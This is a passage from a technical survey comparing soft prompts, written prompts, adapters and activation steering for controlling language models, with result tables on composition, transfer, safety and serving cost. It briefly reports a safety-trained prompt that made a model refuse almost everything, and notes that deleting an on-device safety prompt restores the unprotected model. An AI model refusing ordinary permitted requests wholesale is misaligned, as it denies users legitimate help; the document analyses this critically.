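Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues made a much closer comparison in *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026). They kept the language model frozen and trained one input vector for each behaviour, such as answering in French or using 10 to 50 words, which they placed after the user's request. Each vector is a soft prompt of length one, but its training signal comes from the same model following a written instruction, not from a classifier.

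The teacher is the frozen model with the request x and the instruction. The student is the same model with x and the vector. Both compute next-token probabilities along the same answer y, and gradient descent adjusts the vector to reduce

KL(teacher(y | x, instruction) ‖ student(y | x, vector))

The researchers divided the logits by a temperature of 10 before computing these probabilities. For the three continuations of "The service was" used earlier, this changes the probabilities from 0.57, 0.35 and 0.08 to 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The student therefore has to match the teacher's probabilities for unlikely words as well as for the most likely one. Each vector started at the average embedding of the words in its instruction. Training used 50,000 requests per behaviour, with answers from a 30-billion-parameter model. It drew at random from ten wordings of each instruction so that the vector wouldn't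 depend on one phrasing.

Radevski and colleagues combined behaviours by training one more vector, meaning roughly "and", which goes between two behaviour vectors. During this training, the teacher received both written instructions. The behaviour vectors stayed fixed, so the new vector had to learn a way of combining them that was not specific to any of them. It started at zero, and a penalty on its squared cosine similarity to the behaviour vectors kept it from becoming a copy of one.

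The 15 behaviours, all of which a program can check, covered five languages, four length ranges, three capitalization styles and the number of sentences. The researchers left four behaviours out when training the "and" vector: German, title case, 70 to 90 words, and three sentences. A combination is unfamiliar if it includes any of these four. They trained the vector only on pairs, so every set of three was also a new kind of combination for it.

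The table gives accuracy, the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that followed every rule, averaged over all orders of the rules. Order variance is the largest difference in accuracy between two orders of the same rules, averaged over combinations of rules. A language model rated the quality of the successful answers from 1 to 5.

| Method | Two rules, familiar / unfamiliar | Three rules, familiar / unfamiliar | Order variance, two / three rules | Quality, two / three rules |
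|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | 1.6 / 0.5 | 0.6 / 0.1 | not reported | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| Merged low-rank adapters | 81.5 / 44.8 | 58.4 / 17.6 | order has no effect | 4.7 / 4.6 |
| Written instructions | 90.7 / 71.8 | 83.7 / 54.0 | 7.8 / 18.1 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
| Vectors side by side | 81.3 / 62.1 | 59.6 / 33.2 | 25.3 / 55.8 | 4.8 / 4.8 |
| Vectors with learned "and" | 90.9 / 76.9 | 83.1 / 59.5 | 5.3 / 25.5 | 4.9 / 4.9 |
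| Vectors, "and" and instructions | 92.2 / 76.3 | 87.9 / 62.9 | 4.4 / 15.2 | 4.9 / 4.9 |

The vectors and the written instructions perform practically the same on familiar rules. On unfamiliar combinations, the vectors lead by about 5 points, mostly because of title case, but with three rules they depend more on the order of the rules. The learned "and" is essential to these results. Replacing it with the model's own embedding for the word "and" gave only 47.1% on unfamiliar sets of three.

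The activation steering scores are too low to be a fair measure of that method. A quality of 1.1 means the output was broken, but Braun and colleagues obtained readable summaries with steering vectors computed in a similar way. Exact word counts may be a poor target for a vector that pushes every token in the same direction.

When Radevski and colleagues tested single behaviours on four models, the vectors and the instructions were never more than 1.4 points apart.

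| Model | Instruction | Vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3B | 92.0% | 93.4% | 95.5% |
| Llama 3, 8B | 90.4% | 91.1% | 94.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 92.7% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 91.7% | 92.0% | 91.5% |

This close match is expected, since the vector was trained to imitate the instruction. Combining familiar rules also seems to reduce compliance surprisingly little. Qwen3-8B follows a familiar written rule 94.8% of the time. If compliance with each rule were independent, it would follow two rules at once in about 90% of answers, and the measured figure is 90.7%.

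The vectors' advantage on unfamiliar combinations doesn't hold for every model. With three rules, they beat instructions by 3 to 5.5 points on two Qwen models and SmolLM3, roughly tied on two Llama models, and lost by 2 to 3 points on OLMo and Gemma. Using both together is safer, since it beat instructions alone on all seven models, by 2.4 points on Qwen3-4B and by 12.7 on the 8-billion-parameter Llama. The study has no baseline that repeats the written instruction, so some of this gain could come from giving the model each rule twice.

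A fourth rule, which required answers in the JSON data format, showed the limits of the learned "and". On Qwen3-14B, accuracy was 53.5% with vectors, 64.4% with instructions and 67.5% with both. The vectors' order variance rose to 60 points, so a bad order could greatly reduce accuracy.

These experiments measure how well an input vector can store a behaviour that the model can already produce on request. They don't test tone, sentiment or toxicity, where the rule is harder to check and a classifier would be more useful. Zheng and colleagues' work on safety prompts is the nearest comparison for those. Training with classifiers improved on the written prompt in that work, although most of the gain came from one model.

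A soft prompt can learn something that nobody has managed to put into words. Zhang and colleagues found that written instructions reproduced almost none of the effect of their learned vectors.

### Reading, editing and access

Anyone can read a written prompt and change any sentence they object to, and a reviewer can compare two versions line by line. None of this is possible with a soft prompt, and changing one aspect of its effect usually requires more training.

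Radevski and colleagues' vectors are unusually easy to interpret. The nearest word to the French vector is "French", and the length vectors lie near numbers such as "50". The "and" vector, however, has no close neighbour. The vectors also started as the embeddings of their instructions, and Khashabi and colleagues showed that a vector's nearest words can be misleading.

Researchers have tried translating soft prompts into words. *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts* (2026) trains a translator for one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and another base model would need its own translator. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) has the model describe what it is doing while the soft prompt is in place. It tests this with Qwen3-VL-8B, which takes images and text, on finding objects in specialized images such as aerial photographs. Scores run from 0 to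 100 and measure how well the predicted boxes match the real objects. The soft prompts scored 14.7 and their written descriptions 12.5, but descriptions produced by the same procedure without a soft prompt scored 12.2. The soft prompt added only 0.3 points to the descriptions' score, so the descriptions are of little use for auditing it.

Written prompts also work through any interface that accepts text. Methods that adjust input vectors need more access, even if they don't require gradients from the model. Saglam and Kalogerias (2026), in *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything*, reduce toxicity by adjusting the input embeddings during use. They estimate the gradient by running the model on slightly different embeddings and scoring the results, so they don't need access to the model's internals. But they still have to supply the embeddings directly, which an ordinary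 text interface doesn't allow. For the same reason, no one can use a finished soft prompt through such an interface, however it was trained.

### Moving a prompt to another model

A soft prompt for GPT-2 Large has 1,280 numbers per vector, so it can't be loaded into a model that uses 4,096. Even when two models use vectors of the same length, the same numbers can mean something different in each, because each model learns its own embeddings.

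*Your Model Already Knows* tests transfer between related models by loading the prompts for Qwen3-VL-8B into the newer Qwen3.5-9B without retraining. The average score over 20 sets of images rose from 9.9 to 10.7. The same prompts had raised it from 10.8 to 14.7 on the original model, so the gain on the newer model was about a fifth as large. On the newer model, thirteen sets improved by an average of 2.9 points and seven got worse by an average of 3.1. Because the results vary this much, the standard error of the average gain is at least 0.7 points, and a gain of 0.8 could easily be chance. The researchers had also used the test data to choose where in the input to put the vectors.

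Other work converts the vectors instead of reusing them unchanged. *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer* expresses a soft prompt in a relative space, then searches for vectors in the new model that match this description. In *Don't Start Over*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues train a small adapter for services that store a soft prompt for each user. Upgrading the language model makes all of these prompts obsolete, and the adapter converts them for the new model. Conversion can take much less compute than retraining thousands of prompts. For a single steering prompt, keeping the classifier and training again is probably simpler.

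Written prompts are easier to move between models than soft prompts, but they don't always keep their effect. *PromptBridge* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calls the loss of performance on a new model "model drifting". Prompts optimized for one model seem especially vulnerable. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) optimized prompts for 11 models on a test of logical inference and tried each prompt on the other models. On average, accuracy was 1.4% lower than the receiving model's baseline, so the optimization was usually useless or slightly harmful on other models.

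*How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) found that when written examples were shortened automatically, how well they transferred to other models depended heavily on the source model. The prompt shortened for Gemma 2 9B worked on all five other models, with an average accuracy of 96.7%, while the one for Qwen 2.5 32B worked on none. *A Framework for Prompt Optimization and Translation Across Foundation Models* reports that instructions about meaning transfer reliably, but instructions about output format need adapting. A plain request for a polite tone should therefore be more likely to keep working after a model upgrade than a soft prompt or a heavily tuned text prompt.

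### Searching for written prompts with a classifier

A classifier can also guide a search over written prompts. The search needs no gradients through the steered model, and the resulting prompt can be used through a text interface. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) runs this search with reinforcement learning. A small trainable layer inside a frozen language model generates a five-token prompt. A second frozen model uses the prompt to rewrite a review, and the reward is the sum of a style classifier's score and a content-preservation score. Because some reviews tend to produce higher rewards than others, the method standardizes rewards across several prompts tried on the same review, much as GRPO does within a group of responses.

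The next table gives the results for changing the sentiment of Yelp reviews with the largest GPT-2. The joint score combines content, style and fluency for each sentence.

| Prompt | Content | Style | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.4 | 94.8 | 33.6 |
| Handwritten, average of three | 64.2 | 91.5 | 53.4 |
| RLPrompt | 72.1 | 94.2 | 61.4 |

Deng and colleagues generated 32 candidates for each review and kept the one with the highest reward, so the style score was 94.8 even without a prompt. Most of the steering therefore came from the classifier's selection after generation, and the learned prompt mainly helped preserve the content. When Wang and colleagues tested RLPrompt on GPT-2, the joint score fell from 51.0 with 32 candidates to 10.4 with a single output.

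The prompts that RLPrompt finds are text, but people can't necessarily understand them, as with "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". When Deng and colleagues restricted the search to fluent prompts, it found ones like "I love my life (", and the content score dropped from 72.1 to 52.4. Unreadable prompts learned on small models often worked as well or better on large ones, but those learned on large models lost much of their effect on small ones.

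PromptQuine, the 2025 method behind the GPT-2 and Llama scores at the start of this section, begins with a readable prompt containing a worked example and only deletes tokens. The search copies the prompt, removes one to four random tokens from each copy, and computes each copy's joint score on a small set of reviews. It then produces the next generation from the better copies. Finally, it re-ranks the best candidates on 200 reviews to reduce the influence of lucky scores. The surviving prompts contain only words from the original but are often ungrammatical.

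This search improved Llama's results by 6.6 points. Keeping the original prompt and choosing the best of 32 outputs improved them by 15.2 points, and combining the two methods improved them by 17.7. Selection was therefore the more effective use of the classifier here, but it requires generating 32 texts for each one delivered, while the search is done only once.

*GEPA* (2025) searches for better prompts by having a language model reflect in writing on earlier attempts and revise the prompt. Across six tasks, it beat GRPO by 6% on average, with up to 35 times fewer sampled attempts. The prompts are in ordinary language, so this approach keeps more of the advantages of written prompts. For steering, the language model would need the rejected texts as well as the classifier's scores, because a score of 0.3 doesn't identify what went wrong.

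The image experiments in *Your Model Already Knows* compare optimized written prompts with soft prompts on the same frozen model. Handwritten instructions scored 11.3, GEPA 11.6, and DetPO, a search designed for object detection, 12.5. A soft prompt of one to three vectors, with its position in the input fixed in advance, scored 14.2. These are single runs, and repeating the training with other random seeds changed scores by 20% to 28%. Finding objects is also quite different from controlling tone, but the result supports the idea that gradient training can produce improvements that a search over words misses.

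Searching for a written prompt instead of a soft one does not protect against a faulty classifier. Either search can find a prompt that makes the model produce text the classifier overrates, and if that prompt is unreadable, people cannot detect the problem by reading it.

### Which attributes suit which kind of prompt

Written prompts are the better choice for attributes that people can state as a rule, such as language, length or format, if the model follows instructions well. Trained vectors do about as well on a single rule, which isn't enough to justify the training. If the model often fails when several rules apply at once, adding vectors to the instructions may be worthwhile, as long as someone tests the orders in which they will appear.

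Sentiment, formality and reading level are easy to describe in words, so developers working with a large model should try a written prompt first. They can adjust its strength by changing a few words. Written prompts give weaker control over models of around a billion parameters, so a soft prompt is more likely to be worth the effort. Soft prompts also suit models of this size because these models run on phones, where the developer has full access to the weights and rarely changes the model.

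Soft prompts make the most sense for attributes that are defined mainly by labelled examples. A company may have thousands of replies that its staff marked as right or wrong in tone, but nobody who can explain the difference. A classifier can learn that distinction from the labels and provide the signal for training the soft prompt.

For safety, the evidence favours combining the two methods by training a soft prompt that starts from a written safety prompt, as Zheng and colleagues did. If a model is available only through a text interface, only a written prompt can be used, but a classifier can still help by scoring different versions of the prompt or choosing among several outputs.

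## Control compared with fine-tuning, adapters and activation steering

A developer who has a model's weights can also steer it with full fine-tuning, a low-rank adapter (LoRA) or activation steering. A classifier can supply the training signal for all of these methods, because policy gradients, distillation and the classifier's own gradient can train whichever parameters the developer chooses. The developer's main choice is therefore where in the model to put the trained parameters.

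### What each method changes

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight and usually gives the strongest control. In *Tailor*, though, it beat the soft prompt by only about 4 points, even with plenty of training data.

LoRA leaves a weight matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

In the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS, the matrix W that computes a layer's keys contains 2,880 × 512 = 1,474,560 numbers. A rank-5 adapter's two matrices, B and A, together contain 5 × (2,880 + 512) = 16,960. After training, a developer can merge the adapter by adding BA to W once. Otherwise, the model computes the adapter's contribution separately for every token.

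Activation steering adds a vector v to the hidden state h at a chosen layer, usually at every position:

h′ = h + α·v

The simplest way to find v is to average the hidden states over texts with the attribute and subtract the average over texts without it. Other methods train v by gradient descent. The user can change the strength α from one request to the next.

A steering vector with a fixed α pushes every hidden state the same distance in the same direction. A soft prompt is more flexible because how much each position attends to it depends on the text. An adapter is more flexible still because it can change how queries match keys, which let it learn Petrov and colleagues' counting task when a prefix could not.

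The next table compares typical sizes for GPT-OSS, with two bytes per number.

| Method | Storage per attribute | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | about 40 GB | None |
| LoRA, rank 5, on keys and values | 1.6 MB | None if merged, otherwise extra products in every layer |
| Soft prompt, 256 vectors | 1.5 MB | 256 more positions to attend to |
| Steering vector, one layer | 6 KB | One addition per token |

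### A matched test on safety

Alfarra and colleagues used their guard-distillation loss to train a soft prompt, an adapter and a steering vector on their two 4-bit Llama 3 models. The steering vector acted on the output of layer 13. The adapter had a rank of 2 or 3 so that it would have about as many parameters as the 100-vector prompt. They trained each at seven learning rates, from 0.0006 to 0.003.

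The soft prompt gave the largest safety gain on HarmBench at every learning rate and on both models. The adapter also made the models safer, but the soft prompt's lead over it exceeded 20% in some cases. The steering vector made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe.

The researchers conclude that soft prompts offer a better balance of safety and usefulness than the other two methods. But they measured usefulness and unnecessary refusals only for soft prompts. Since a model can get a high safety score by refusing almost everything, as one did with their KL-trained prompt, the comparison supports only the claim about safety.

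The size of the soft prompt's lead over the adapter also depends on the judge, a Llama Guard model. When Granite Guardian, a guard model from another family, judged the soft prompts, the models already scored 92.25% and 95.75% without any prompt, and the soft prompts added 6 and 2.75 points. With Granite Guardian as the judge, the soft prompt could lead by 20 points only if the adapter made the models considerably less safe.

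### Was the test fair to adapters?

Matching the parameter counts restricts the adapter to a small part of the model. In the smaller Llama, 100 soft vectors contain 204,800 numbers. An adapter on every weight matrix in the layers would need about 705,000, even at the lowest rank, 1. At the matched size, an adapter of rank 2 or 3 can therefore cover only one or two matrices per layer, most likely in the attention mechanism. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* reports that attention-only adapters do worse than adapters on all the weight matrices, even with the same number of parameters.

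There is also little practical reason for the match. An adapter with 705,000 numbers takes up 1.4 megabytes, so a phone that can hold the model has room for it. A more useful comparison would give each method its best configuration and then measure memory and speed.

The learning rates are harder to judge. According to Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, LoRA typically needs a rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues used 0.0002 for their rank-16 adapters, a third of the lowest rate Alfarra and colleagues tried. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate stays roughly constant across ranks or varies inversely with rank, depending on the adapter's starting values and scaling. If it stays constant, 0.0002 would also suit rank 2 or 3, but Alfarra and colleagues tested no rate that low. If it varies inversely,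 the equivalent rate would be about 0.001 to 0.0016, well inside the range they tested.

Trying seven learning rates is still much better than trying one. *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants. The methods worked best at different rates, but once the rate was tuned for each, their best results were within 1–2% of one another. Many published advantages could therefore come from a rate that happened to suit one method.

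The steering vector was at a bigger disadvantage because it contained only a hundredth as many numbers as the soft prompt. Alfarra and colleagues attribute its failure to a lack of capacity, but the training settings may also have contributed. In *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained vectors to make Gemma 2 9B mention a given concept, and scored the responses from 0 to 2. Vectors trained with the strength fixed at 1 had scored 0.02 in earlier work, while training the strength together with the direction gave 0.82. Bao and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.04 for the direction, 13 times the highest rate in the safety test.

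A soft prompt and an adapter performed almost equally well in a test on a single task, with a larger model and a different objective. Zhang and colleagues trained a 256-vector prompt and a rank-5 adapter on the same 28,946 correct answers from a mathematics teacher model. The adapter covered only the key and value matrices and had 10% more parameters than the prompt. The prompt recovered 96.06% of the teacher's gain and the adapter 95.72%, a difference of about 0.05 points of accuracy.

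### Joining separately trained prompts

A developer may want several attributes at once, or want to add one later without retraining the rest. Zhang and colleagues tested this by joining their four single-subject prompts end to end at the start of the input to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Each prompt was distilled from its own teacher. In half of the training examples, they placed 128 to 256 tokens of other text before the prompt so that it would learn to work after unfamiliar input.

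The joined prompts were compared with retraining the whole model on all four teachers together, and with merging four rank-16 adapters trained on the same data as the prompts. The better merging method, TIES, keeps only the largest changes in each adapter and resolves conflicts where the adapters' changes have opposite signs.

| Method | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Instructions | Average |
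|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | 55.94 | 58.61 | 44.38 | 42.71 | 50.41 |
| Each teacher on its own subject | 81.77 | 66.92 | 50.44 | 67.33 | 66.61 |
| Each prompt on its own subject | 80.89 | 64.67 | 49.24 | 66.71 | 65.38 |
| Four prompts joined | 80.47 | 64.67 | 57.77 | 68.42 | 67.83 |
| Whole model retrained | 83.28 | 66.24 | 55.21 | 66.42 | 67.79 |
| Four adapters merged | 81.41 | 64.00 | 56.66 | 62.67 | 66.19 |

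The joined prompts and the retrained model score effectively the same. The mathematics test has only 30 problems, so one problem can change the four-subject average by up to 0.8 points.

The joined prompts averaged 1.64 points more than the merged adapters, with most of the lead coming from the instruction-following benchmark. Uneven tuning may explain part of it. Zhang and colleagues chose the prompts' optimizer and learning rate on that same benchmark, but report only one learning rate for the adapters. With AdamW, a standard optimizer, the joined prompts averaged 66.60, just 0.41 points above the merged adapters. Switching to Muon, a newer optimizer, added the other 1.23 points.

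The merging method also affects the scores. When the researchers added the four adapters at full strength, the instruction score rose to 69.88, above that of the prompts, but the programming score fell to 56.06. The study doesn't report how each adapter performed alone, so it's unclear how much any weakness comes from the adapters themselves and how much from merging them. The result still weakens Radevski and colleagues' claim that methods which modify a model's internals can't combine behaviours they haven't been trained on together.

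Adding the prompts one at a time raised the average from 50.41 to 60.99, 61.67, 63.67 and finally 67.83. The prompts affected each other. Adding the programming prompt lowered the instruction score by about 2 points, and removing the mathematics prompt from the full set lowered the science score by 6.54 points but raised the programming score by 1.87. Reversing the order of all four changed the average by only 0.11.

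Training each new prompt with the earlier ones already in place worked less well. The final average was 65.17, and the instruction score fell from 66.71 to 52.71 when the second prompt was added, even though the first prompt had not changed. Training each prompt with varied text in front of it seems to have been more useful. In the AdamW runs, this raised the average of the joined prompts from 64.50 to 66.60. The same technique would be easy to add to classifier-based training, where joining separately trained prompts has caused larger drops in performance, as *Tailor* found with sentiment and food.

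Zhang and colleagues also ran six tests outside the four subjects, covering refusals, truthfulness, tool use, factual knowledge, difficult reasoning and financial questions. The joined prompts averaged 56.6, the merged adapters 53.8, the retrained model 53.5 and the frozen model 50.3. The largest lead was in tool use, and without that test the average lead over the adapters shrinks from 2.8 points to 1.7. This comparison used the weaker of the two methods for merging adapters, and all the composition results come from one frozen model and four subjects. The results show that joined prompts can match the alternatives, but it's too early to expect this for every model or for attributes such as tone.

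### What serving costs

Adapters slow generation most when every request needs a different one, because the server can't merge them all into one set of weights. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a single Nvidia B200 chip running GPT-OSS, with inputs of 20,480 tokens and responses of 512. With 32 requests running at once, each with its own soft prompt or rank-4 adapter, the server produced 715 tokens per second with soft prompts and 299 with adapters. It produced 721 with neither. The server returned the first token within 17 seconds for 95% of requests with soft prompts, and within 39 seconds for 95% of requests with adapters.

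These conditions suit soft prompts well. The 256 vectors lengthened the input by only 1.25%, but they would more than double a 200-token input. Even if the server stores the prompt's keys and values, every generated token still has to attend to them. The keys and values also take up more memory than the vectors. For GPT-OSS, the simple formula gives up to 12.6 megabytes, compared with 1.5 megabytes for the stored prompt. Joining four prompts quadruples both the added attention computation and the memory.

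The study did not test a merged adapter, which would be the natural choice if all requests needed the same steering. A merged adapter adds no computation, while the 100-vector safety prompt added 9–10% per token on small models. Soft prompts therefore have a clear speed advantage for a service with many customers and many attributes, but not for a phone with one fixed safety setting. If the phone uses 4-bit weights, however, merging requires rounding them again, which could lose some of the adapter's effect.

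### How activation steering compares

*AxBench* (2025) is the best-known benchmark for steering language models. It tests how well a model can answer ordinary instructions while incorporating one of 500 concepts, such as references to the Golden Gate Bridge. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 separately on its use of the concept, its relevance to the instruction and its fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets zero on any of them gets zero overall.

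Its best-known result was that simple baselines beat sparse autoencoders, networks that break hidden states into thousands of features researchers can strengthen or weaken. Jørgensen and Hansen dispute part of this in *Steering LLMs?* (2026), where they came close to the benchmark's LoRA score by using a supervised procedure to select and label the autoencoders' features.

Trained steering vectors can now beat written prompts on this benchmark. Bao and colleagues' best vectors scored 0.80 on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 0.70 for a written prompt, and 1.10 on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, compared with 1.06. On Gemma 2 9B the written prompt scored higher, with 1.08 compared with 0.91 for the vectors.

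But *AxBench* covers few side effects, so Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, built SteerScope, which also tests knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. They compared 23 methods on two Gemma 2 models, varying the strength where a method allowed it. No activation steering method expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt without also causing more side effects overall.

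The next table gives some of their results for the 2-billion-parameter model. The figures are changes on the 0-to-2 scales, measured on English instructions.

| Method | Gain in concept score | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Trained steering at all layers (A-PSR) | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
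| Difference of averages (DiffMean) | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

The row for full fine-tuning covers only 13 concepts, while the others cover 50. Even so, loss of relevance is clearly not limited to activation steering. The training text may be part of the cause. Bao and colleagues point out that the examples in *AxBench* teach a model to include the concept but not to balance it against the instruction. A soft prompt trained on the same examples would probably lose relevance too.

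*AxBench*, SteerScope and the experiments of Bao and colleagues all omit soft prompts, so none compares them directly with activation steering. The closest evidence comes from an experiment in which Bao and colleagues apply vectors to only four tokens of the user's prompt, two at the start and two at the end. These vectors influence the response mainly through the stored keys and values, as a soft prompt does. The table compares how these vectors and vectors applied at every token affect accuracy on a shortened version of GSM8K.

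| Model | No steering | Written prompt | Vector at every token | Vector at four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 2B | 79.0% | 61.0% | 10.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 93.0% | 88.6% | 8.6% | 68.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 97.0% | 93.4% | 6.6% | 78.2% |

Changing every hidden state almost destroyed the models' ability to solve the problems. Restricting the change to four tokens preserved most of that ability, though written prompts did even less harm. This suggests that a soft prompt should also interfere less with reasoning than a vector applied throughout, but this would need a direct test. A soft prompt works differently from activation steering, since it adds new positions and leaves the embeddings of the user's own words unchanged.

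### Steering the last hidden state with an outside evaluator

Activation steering can also use a classifier whose gradient isn't available. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add vectors just before the final matrix that turns hidden states into logits. If W is that matrix, b its fixed offsets and hₜ the last hidden state at position t, the next-token probabilities become

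softmax(W(hₜ + uₜ) + b)

Their method, MISVO, finds a new set of vectors uₜ for every request:

1. All the vectors start at zero, and the model writes 16 or 32 responses.
2. The evaluator scores each response, and the method subtracts the leave-one-out baseline, as in policy gradients for soft prompts.
3. Each vector moves in the direction that makes the better responses more likely, while a penalty pulls the output back towards that of the original model.
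4. The model writes new responses with the updated vectors. After 16 or 32 rounds, the user receives the highest-scoring response from any round.

The gradient passes only through the final matrix, so the method doesn't need backpropagation through the model's layers. Soft prompt tuning requires that backpropagation because the prompt enters at the input, before those layers.

The penalty approximates the KL divergence from the original model. At each position, it is half the variance of the logit changes, weighted by the original probabilities. In the earlier example, "slow" had a probability of 0.574, "fine" 0.348 and "superb" 0.078. Adding 1 to all three logits gives a penalty of zero because the probabilities stay the same. Adding 1 to "slow" alone gives a penalty of 0.122, and adding 1 to "superb" alone gives 0.036. The true KL divergences are 0.099 and 0.061, so the approximation is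 rough for changes of this size. Entesari and colleagues prove that it becomes accurate as the changes shrink.

Experiments compared MISVO with an earlier pre-logit method and best-of-n sampling on open-ended questions and programming, using models of about 1 to 14 billion parameters and the same number of responses for each method. MISVO had the highest average reward in five of seven settings and tied with best-of-n for the highest in a sixth. In a separate test on a 1.2-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the measured KL divergence from 162 to 47 and slightly raised the reward. For the open-ended questions, the same reward model guided the search and scored the results, so some of the gain may come from exploiting that model's mistakes.

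The method generates 256 or 1,024 responses for each request, which is far too many for an ordinary chatbot. It makes more sense when the evaluator changes from user to user, or when one good answer is worth a lot of computation. If the attribute stays the same, a soft prompt needs that kind of search only once, during training.

### Removing the steering, and living with it

A developer can restore the original model exactly by deleting a soft prompt, a steering vector or an adapter that was kept separate from the model's weights. Restoring it after full fine-tuning requires a saved copy of the old weights. Subtracting a merged adapter nearly restores the original weights, but rounding can leave small differences.

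A soft prompt is easy to remove, which is convenient for a style setting but a weakness for a safety measure. Anyone who can edit the files on a device could delete a safety prompt and get back the unprotected model. Removing safety training from the weights takes more work.

A control method also has to keep working whatever else enters the input. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that later input could undo much of the steering from both written prompts and low-rank adapters.

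While a prompt is attached, it may change the model's behavior on unrelated tasks. Zhang and colleagues' prompts changed the scores on all six outside tests, mostly for the better, but freezing the model does not guarantee improvement. They tested only one safety property, whether the model answers safe requests and refuses unsafe ones, and warn that prompts may affect other safety properties, alone or in combination. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical as prompts are added. Four prompts give 15 possible sets, or 64 if the order matters.
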